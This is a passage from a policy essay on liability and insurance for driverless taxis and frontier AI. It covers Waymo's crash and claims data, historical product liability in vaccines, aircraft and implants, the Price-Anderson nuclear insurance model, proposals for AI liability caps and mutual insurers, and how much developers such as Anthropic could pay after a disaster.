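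Waymo did this analysis itself, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and anyone can download the data and check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, separately compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, so its figure doesn't contradict Waymo's. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that the taxis did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2025, so that result is probably based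 on few miles.

Nobody yet knows how many deaths the taxis prevent. Waymo includes deaths in the table's last row but doesn't report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the national rate of about one death per 86 million miles, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would be hard to distinguish from luck. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can leave out conditions that would make the software fail on a real road.

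The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that a car today may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But the total was only 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so the taxis drove more than half the current total in the following nine months.

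A larger problem is that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives have no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If a taxi drives two miles for every mile it carries someone, it has 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64% below the rate for human drivers, not 82%. Someone who gives up a private car for a driverless taxi therefore makes the streets safer by less than the headline figure suggests. The safety gain would be larger for someone who gives up a human-driven taxi, which also drives some miles empty.

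### Fewer insurance claims

Crash rates don't show how much a company pays. The closest public evidence on payments comes from two studies of liability claims, in which people ask an insurer or company to pay for harm they blame on a car. Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared claims against Waymo with claims against private drivers in the same postal areas.

The first study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims for human drivers. The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021), the reductions were 86% and 90%.

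On these figures, liability probably costs Waymo less per mile than it costs human drivers. If Waymo has 92% fewer injury claims, its average payment per claim would have to be more than 12.5 times that of human drivers for it to pay more per mile. A difference that large is possible for a catastrophic injury but unlikely on average. In the earlier per-mile example, drivers paid for 40% of the harm they caused, so paying for all of it would make the average payment only 2.5 times as large.

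The claim counts also include any extra claims people made because a rich company owns the car. If people often blamed Waymo for crashes that others caused, as Marchant and Bazzi predict, the effect was too small to cancel out its lower crash rate.

However, the studies count claims rather than dollars, and a few very large awards could change the total paid. Even if Waymo pays less than drivers do, the difference may understate its safety advantage, because drivers don't pay for all the harm they cause.

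### What has slowed driverless taxis down

Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, according to Hubbard. It offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Given this rapid growth, liability is probably not a serious obstacle for a company with Alphabet's money, though nobody can observe how fast Waymo would have grown without the threat of lawsuits.

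A smaller company might find liability harder to manage. California requires a manufacturer of driverless cars to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, while an ordinary driver needs only $30,000 of cover for each injured person. The $5 million requirement is trivial for Alphabet but could matter to a start-up. Judging by the firms that survive may therefore understate how much liability harms the industry.

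When General Motors ended its Cruise taxi business in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits the year before, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Fear of future claims may have contributed to GM's decision, but GM did not give it as a reason.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over failures that had injured nobody. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, and had gradually restored them from late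 July.

Liability did not cause the ban. According to Waymo, there were no collisions, so probably nobody had damages to sue for. A regulator acted on a technical weakness in the cars before it hurt anyone. Waymo's 82% figure leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to show that the regulator was wrong.

The order covered only California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped driverless freeway rides in every market. Liability may have influenced that decision. If Waymo had continued the rides elsewhere and a car had hit a road worker in Phoenix, the victim's lawyer could have shown the jury that the company knew about the danger. Waymo also had its reputation and its relations with other regulators to consider. If the prospect of a lawsuit contributed, liability encouraged a reasonable precaution.

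### Childhood vaccines

Vaccines provide stronger evidence that liability can suppress a useful product. Lawsuits by families against makers of the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, rose from an average of two a year between 1978 and 1980 to 217 a year between 1985 and 1987.

Drawing on work by the economist Richard Manning, Polinsky and Shavell report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability raised the vaccine's price twenty-fold and reduced the number of preschool children who had it by more than a million. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, so the lawsuits had not made it safer. They cost about five dollars in legal expenses for every dollar that victims received.

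Other things may have contributed to the fall in vaccinations, such as a 1982 television documentary that frightened parents about the vaccine's side effects. Developing and licensing a safer vaccine can take many years. Japan had used a purified whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects since 1981, but American regulators did not license one until 1991. The lack of improvement by the late 1980s therefore doesn't prove that lawsuits would never have led to a better product.

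As with driverless cars, much of the benefit of vaccines goes to people who don't buy them, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect other children. When liability raises the price, parents consider the risk to their own child but may ignore the risk to other children.

Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. Buyers pay for it through a tax on each dose. Since October 1988, manufacturers have not been liable for unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. A manufacturer that reduces side effects doesn't pay a lower tax rate, so regulators have to put more pressure on manufacturers to improve safety.

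### Small aircraft

American makers of small planes spent $24 million defending and paying liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Their sales fell from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 1,143 in 1988. Cessna, one of the largest manufacturers, stopped making several models.

The plane manufacturers blamed the cost of liability. Planes can fly for decades, so a company could face lawsuits over thousands of old planes while selling very few new ones. It could recover the cost only from new buyers, and higher prices drove more of them away. A taxi operator has less of this problem because it earns fares from its old cars and can update or retire them.

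Liability was probably not the only cause of the fall in sales, which began around the time of a recession and high fuel prices. Buyers could also choose from a large stock of used planes. Much of the evidence against liability came from Robert Martin, a lawyer who had represented the manufacturer Beech Aircraft before Congress.

Martin compared fatal accident rates for small aircraft before and after manufacturers became strictly liable. The rate fell steeply from 1950 to 1969 and more slowly from 1970 to 1989. This suggests that heavier liability did not greatly improve safety, but it is weak evidence that liability did harm, because the easiest safety improvements may have come first. Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability increased accidents. They argued that it made new planes so expensive that people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. If they are right, liability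 kept a safer product from replacing a more dangerous one.

In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed making small piston-engined planes, although the industry's sales never came close to their 1978 level. The timing fits the manufacturers' complaint about liability, but the economy was also growing strongly.

The age limit also allowed a better test of safety. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents became less likely once planes reached 18 years old and their manufacturers became exempt from liability. Owners and pilots also seemed to take more care, presumably because they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This result applies less well to driverless taxis, whose passengers can do little to prevent a crash. It also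 doesn't show how manufacturers would design new planes without liability, because they are still liable for the first 18 years.

### Medical implants

A small company's inability to pay can also discourage a larger one from supplying it. In 1990, a company called Vitek went bankrupt after many of its jaw implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont won most of the cases, but it had earned only a few cents from the material in each implant, so even a small chance of a lawsuit made the business unattractive. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

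Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials used in implants did not fall significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of the material suppliers' market. Liability risk rose suddenly because a few products failed, which makes this design stronger than comparing an industry before and after a change in the law.

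Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, because some of the missing inventions might have failed as badly as Vitek's, while others might have saved lives. In 1998, Congress shielded most suppliers of implant materials from these lawsuits.

The implant case shows a drawback of making a rich supplier pay when its customer cannot. The rule that Hay and Spier studied works well if the supplier can charge for the expected harm, but DuPont could not easily have charged enough for a few cents' worth of Teflon or monitored every company that used it. An AI developer might similarly refuse to sell its model to small medical companies if it had to pay for their mistakes. But it would have more control than DuPont did, because it could monitor how customers used a model on its servers and charge riskier customers more.

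### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell use evidence from vaccines, aircraft and cars to argue that the costs of product liability often exceed its benefits. They reason that customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous and regulators already require many precautions, so liability is worthwhile only if it adds enough to these pressures to justify its legal costs. Their argument does not assume that juries are biased or that awards are too large.

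John Graham found no measurable effect of product liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, and found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to concern for their reputations. Lawsuits were not essential to any of the improvements, though they may have made some happen sooner, partly through bad publicity.

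Liability can also help by making dangerous products more expensive, but Polinsky and Shavell argue that legal costs often push the price too high. Suppose a product causes its buyer an average of $1 of harm, but the buyer expects only 50 cents. Without liability, the product seems 50 cents cheaper than it is. With liability, the seller adds $1 for damages and about 33 cents for its own legal costs, and the buyer expects to spend about 17 cents on a lawyer. The product now seems 50 cents too expensive. In their model, liability improves buying decisions only if people underestimate the risk by more than 50% or overestimate it by more than 100%.

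Their third argument concerns compensation. About 85% of Americans had health insurance when they wrote, so many victims already had some cover for their medical bills. Damages for pain and suffering add to a product's price, but Polinsky and Shavell argue that most people would not buy insurance against pain. They calculate that a buyer with $200,000 and a 1% chance of receiving $100,000 for pain would be $366 worse off, because the award adds $1,000 to the price. Steven Croley and Jon Hanson argue that people do want such insurance.

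In *The Easy Case for Products Liability*, Zipursky and Goldberg (2010) reply that Polinsky and Shavell come nowhere near proving their claim, even if one accepts their focus on costs and benefits, and that they leave out several benefits of lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell defend their scepticism in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

The critics are right that the evidence on safety is thin. Most of the studies track accident rates as liability increased, but regulation and technology were changing too, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected. The studies also measure the effect of increasing existing liability, which may be much smaller than the effect of abolishing liability altogether. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that regulation and customer pressure may be unusually strong in the three industries.

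Their argument is also limited to harm to a company's own customers. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, such as a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi. The same distinction applies to other AI systems. A business can stop paying for an AI model that makes costly mistakes, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer whose model the attackers used.

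## Nuclear power's compulsory insurance and proposals to copy it for AI

A nuclear accident, like an AI disaster, can cost more than the company responsible is worth. In the 1950s American utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers offered none. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to insure against harm to the public and limits how much they can owe. Several proposals for AI copy parts of the act.

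### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

| Harm to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers of the damaged plant |
| Next $15.8 billion or so | The operators of every reactor, up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress decides |

These limits date from 2023 and 2024. Operators buy the first layer in advance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies that share the risk. The second layer costs them nothing until an accident uses up the first. Every operator then owes the same amount per reactor, whoever caused the accident. If the harm came to $5 billion, ANI would pay $500 million and the operators of about 95 reactors would pay roughly $47 million per reactor. No reactor's share can exceed about $25 million a year, so they could spread the payments over two years.

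In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The operator's cover also pays for anyone else who is liable, such as the company that built the reactor. If damages exceed the limit, the act commits Congress to do whatever it finds necessary to compensate victims. Congress could charge the industry more or spend taxpayers' money.

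The 2011 Fukushima accident would have far exceeded the American limit. In 2023 the Japanese government put its total cost at 23.4 trillion yen, then about $160 billion. About a third was for dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson's liability cover would not pay for. The rest, mainly compensation and decontamination, was over $100 billion, more than six times the limit. The worst American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost ANI about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and no accident has reached the second layer.

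### What the cap is worth to operators

Because of the limit, operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents, and economists treat the saving as a subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure for a new reactor at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of its electricity.

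The answer depends heavily on how often very large accidents happen. If one did $100 billion of harm, about $84 billion would be above the limit:

| Chance of the accident, per reactor per year | Value of the cap, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $840,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million |

The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That record supports the bottom row, although American plants may be safer than average. Even $8.4 million is about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor, so the cap probably does little to make nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a similar table for an AI developer would have to cover a much wider range.

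### What insurers did at the plants

ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect and rate each plant, and a poor rating raises the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry keeps largely private, so ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. The agreement is weaker evidence that ANI's inspections made any plant safer, and ANI was already insuring operators against claims from the public when Three Mile Island melted down.

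The bigger change came afterwards, when operators realised that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its customers. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. When one operator ignored INPO's warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

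Researchers who have studied INPO consider it unusually effective. But it worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut plants down and that also became stricter after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance. NEIL also mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, and they want to prevent accidents partly because they would lose a reactor worth billions of dollars.

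The shared second layer seems to have done less for safety. Reddy writes in a newsletter post that operators founded INPO partly because another company's negligence could cost them money. The timing weakens this explanation, because Congress added the shared layer in 1975 and operators founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The layer also gives an operator little extra reason to look after its own plant, because the owner of a single reactor would owe at most $166 million whether the accident happened there or at another company's plant.

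### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or damage to critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, even if it had been careful. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance.

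If only the developer were liable, victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer, the maker of an app or the app's user. A rich developer also could not shift liability to a start-up that cannot pay. But a power company that carelessly gave a model control of its equipment would owe its customers nothing. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently. This argument is convincing when a model escapes during testing, but less so when a customer does something the developer warned against.

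The cap is harder to defend. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. That is true of smaller developers. Suppose the cap were $200 billion, a figure Trout uses as an example, and each developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster:

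| Developer's assets | Expected payment now | Expected payment with a fully insured $200bn cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $50m a year | $200m a year |
| $500bn | $500m a year | $200m a year |

The richer developer would pay less than before, and either developer would pay only 2% of the $10 billion in expected harm. Trout replies that a cap much above $200 billion would only make developers do less work, without making them more careful. But doing less is an improvement if the work does more expected harm than good. Trout's better argument is that high premiums could delay AI's benefits to third parties.

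Insurers could not supply $200 billion of cover anyway. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, written a year later, says no company can buy more than about $20 billion.

### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against harms that private insurers cannot cover, and charge them for it. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. The fee would be due before anything went wrong, so unlike Weil's punitive damages, it would not depend on near misses.

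The government did something similar for nuclear power before the industry's shared layer took over, but it set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor. Trout wants fees to depend on risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys.

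The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn money if their estimate is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict on average that 20% of them will put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, but 30% do, those 30% earn money. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each expert can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest too.

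Developers would still gain by understating the danger, so Trout proposes that most respondents be independent experts. A developer's own answers could also be ignored when setting its fee. Developers that colluded to give low estimates would be fined heavily, and whistleblowers would be rewarded.

The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if nearly all of them shared a mistaken belief, they could report it honestly and the fee would be wrong. Experience would eventually correct such a mistake about everyday risks, but a disaster expected once in 1,000 years provides almost no feedback.

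Trout also suggests basing the fee on computing power, which could repeat the mistake in the nuclear fee. Suppose ten similar developers each cause $10 billion of expected harm a year, and one of them can halve its own risk for $1 billion. If experts assess each developer separately, that developer saves $5 billion in fees and makes the change. If they assess only the average risk of a model of that size, everyone's fee falls by 5%. The developer then saves only $0.5 billion and has no financial reason to act. To avoid this, the experts surveyed would have to assess each company's safety work, which outsiders may know little about.

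The fees would pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $1 million, the project receives $1 million. If four developers give $250,000 each, it receives $4 million, of which the government adds $3 million. This encourages rivals to pay for research that would help them all.

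Trout accepts that no government could compensate anyone after human extinction. For extinction risks, the fee would work only as a tax on risky activity.

### When insurers reduce risk

An insurer can make companies safer only if they would otherwise be too careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that frontier developers would otherwise take too little care to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders, because they are racing each other, safety research also benefits their rivals, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. In a survey, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be prioritized more. Developers have less need of an insurer's pressure to prevent everyday errors, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because customers already punish them for those.

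Whether the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages depends on the customers, the risk and the insurer:

| What helps an insurer reduce risk | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers, worth inspecting closely | Yes | Yes |
| A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual | ANI and NEIL | None for catastrophes |
| Clear, strict liability | Yes, for serious accidents | No, the law is unsettled |
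| Technology that changes slowly | Yes | No |
| Harm mostly from accidents | Yes | Partly, since criminals may misuse models |
| Harm that is easy to trace | Partly, since cancers can take decades to appear | Partly, since users can run copies without keeping records |

Strict liability matters because an insurer can also save money by helping its customers win lawsuits. Cyber insurers have sometimes sent lawyers whose advice kept damaging information hidden. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge a company's care by what its competitors do.

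Insurers could therefore do a lot to help with frontier AI, but it has few of the features that made nuclear plants easy to supervise. The paper proposes a mandate covering only the leading developers and only catastrophes, with policies of at least $2 billion. Insurers could not apply their normal exclusions for attacks on infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be unlikely to challenge the parent's decisions. A broader mandate with a limit of around $100 million would be worse, since insurers would probably sell cheap policies and wait to see what went wrong.

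Even $2 billion of cover is a tiny part of a $10 trillion disaster, so the premium alone would give a developer little reason to reduce its risk. According to the paper, insurers said they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. A developer that halved its risk might save at most $100 million of that, which would not pay for the $1 billion safety measure in the earlier example. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover. The developer could not legally operate without cover, so the insurer would in effect be a private licensing body.

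The paper concludes that limited assets are not the main problem insurance would solve for the largest developers, because they could pay $20 billion themselves. This reverses the view in Trout's earlier work. Compulsory insurance might still make these companies safer through inspections and shared research, but most of the underdeterrence from a trillion-dollar disaster would remain.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

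Insurers have sometimes priced risk well with very few losses to learn from. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers were charging as if serious damage to a reactor core would happen once every 400 reactor-years. An official report in 1975 had estimated once every 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Insurers usually add a margin when they are unsure, so their higher figure may have reflected caution more than insight.

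Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought about, even without much data, but can do nothing about dangers that haven't occurred to them.

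Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would be cheap and could reveal dangers that insurers had missed. It would help less in judging whether one developer is safer than another. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this, because cyber insurers have struggled with similar judgements. Insurers could still charge more to companies that deploy AI more widely, and refuse to cover those that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't require a second login step. Charging by scale would discourage risky activity but would not reward companies for taking more care.

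AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an insurer, unlike an auditor paid by the developer, would at least have money at stake in assessing the risk correctly. Its model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles. Those insurers can check the ratings against real crashes, but an AI insurer could not check its assessments of catastrophic risk this way.

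A flaw in one popular AI model could also affect thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas a meltdown normally affects one plant. Cyber insurers have survived smaller simultaneous losses, including about $3 billion from the NotPetya malware of 2017. But they limit or exclude coverage for the largest losses, so victims bear the rest.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in funds from outside the insurance industry, though all existing catastrophe bonds together are worth only tens of billions of dollars.

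### Sharing losses among AI companies

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of insurance for AI: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for frequent smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the largest losses. The federal layer would need to charge premiums that reflect the risk. The government's terrorism programme charges a flat rate, and only after an attack, and the insurers it covers seem to manage their exposure less carefully than insurers in comparable countries.

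Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the alternative, a plan to make frontier companies share whatever damages one of them cannot pay. Victims would receive more, and each company would have a reason to watch its rivals. If five developers were worth $500 billion each, they could together pay a quarter of the damages from a $10 trillion disaster, instead of the 5% that one could pay alone. But investors would probably leave the whole industry after a disaster. If the other four companies lost half their value, the five could pay only 15%.

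The developer that caused the disaster would still lose no more than its own $500 billion, so the plan would give it no further reason to be careful unless its rivals could monitor and pressure it. Nuclear operators inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but AI companies guard their methods closely, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate.

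In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual, an insurer owned by the frontier AI companies it covers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong. All three work for the same AI insurer, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

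Members of a mutual could lend it their engineers, as nuclear operators do with INPO, which would answer the objection that insurers lack expertise. The mutual would return any surplus to its members, so safer practices would save them money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that the government encourage a mutual by threatening to force private insurers to form a pool like ANI, which would be more expensive.

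The precedents give less reason to expect that an AI mutual would protect strangers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. Its members insured their own houses, much as NEIL's members insure their own reactors. An AI mutual would mostly cover harm to strangers, and it would give its members no additional reason to prevent losses above the policy limit.

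Mutuals can cover third-party claims. Large American law firms use them to insure against malpractice claims, and shipowners' mutuals cover over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But these insurers receive claims regularly, which gives members a reason to expel a careless firm or charge it more. An AI mutual might go decades without a catastrophe, while its members saved money every year by keeping its standards low. Members could also set standards that made it harder for new competitors to join. An outside regulator would need to approve the standards and be able to stop a developer that broke them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor.

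## What frontier AI developers could pay and what insurers will cover

Anthropic's finances are the best documented of any company that mainly develops frontier AI, because it had to publish accounts before going public in November 2026. The sale of shares valued the company at about $1.49 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). After a disaster, victims could probably collect only a small part of that amount.

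### Cash and commitments

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the filing put Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion. Anthropic then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Dina reports a private sale of another $26 billion to business partners. Adding both sales to Tully's figure gives roughly $230 billion, less whatever the company has spent since June.

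Anthropic's reported loss is a poor guide to what it could pay. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of this to an accounting charge. Anthropic recorded the charge because notes it had issued, which convert into shares, had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, and the business brought in more cash than it spent.

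Anthropic's commitments matter more. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments at about $800 billion.

Less is known about OpenAI's cash. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, but it is still losing money, so the amount it raised is only a rough guide to what it has left.

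Alphabet is in a much stronger position. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Alphabet also made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. It is spending heavily on AI and plans to raise $80 billion for this, the plan being reported in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

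### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect it to make. Victims sue the company, not its shareholders, so they cannot take shares that people already own. The company could sell new shares to pay victims, but only at the price investors would accept after the disaster.

That price could be very low. In October 2026, Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Three weeks later, during a general fall in AI shares, Anthropic went public at a valuation at least $300 billion lower. A developer whose model had just caused a catastrophe might also lose customers, staff and its permission to operate.

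BP lost about half its market value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. It still paid about $65 billion over the following years, because the rest of its oil business kept making money. The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 over wildfires its power lines had started. It agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, half in its own shares, which were worth much less than planned when the victims' fund received them. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival, which PG&E's customers could not easily do.

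Victims would also have to share with other creditors. Suppose a disaster closed Anthropic while it had $230 billion in cash, and its suppliers lost $150 billion on the broken contracts, even after finding other customers for most of their computers. (The $150 billion is invented.) If victims were owed $1 trillion, they and the suppliers would each receive 20 cents per dollar owed, so victims would collect $200 billion. Anthropic could pay everyone in full only if the harm came to no more than $80 billion.

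The company's models might be worth something to a buyer, but probably not much if one of them had caused the disaster.

### How large a disaster each developer could pay for

| Event | Estimated cost | Share that $230bn would cover |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | $10bn | All |
| Deepwater Horizon, cost to BP | $65bn | All |
| Fukushima, apart from dismantling the plant | Over $100bn | All, if the cost was below $230bn |
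| Cyberattack on a major payments system (hypothetical) | $3.5tn | 7% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16tn | 1.4% |

The payments figure comes from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, which estimated in 2023 that such an attack would cost the world between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, depending on severity. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19, and about half of their total was for deaths and poor health. These estimates give an idea of what a severe cyberattack or an engineered disease might cost, though neither concerns an AI accident.

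A court might award much less than these totals. American tort law generally doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales while card payments are down. A developer might therefore escape much of the cost of a cyberattack even if it could afford to pay.

Anthropic could probably pay somewhere between $80 billion and $230 billion in damages before becoming insolvent. The higher figure assumes that Anthropic stays in business, pays its suppliers out of revenue, and still has its cash, much of which it needs for computing power. OpenAI could probably pay around $100 billion or less.

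Alphabet could perhaps pay several hundred billion dollars, especially if it could spread the payments over many years, as BP did. The $500 billion developer in the earlier examples is therefore closer to Alphabet than to Anthropic or OpenAI. But Alphabet's lawyers might argue that only a subsidiary was liable.

### Insurance for the developers

Insurance adds very little to these sums. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about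 a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's cash.

Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every serious risk in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has also said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that make AI models.

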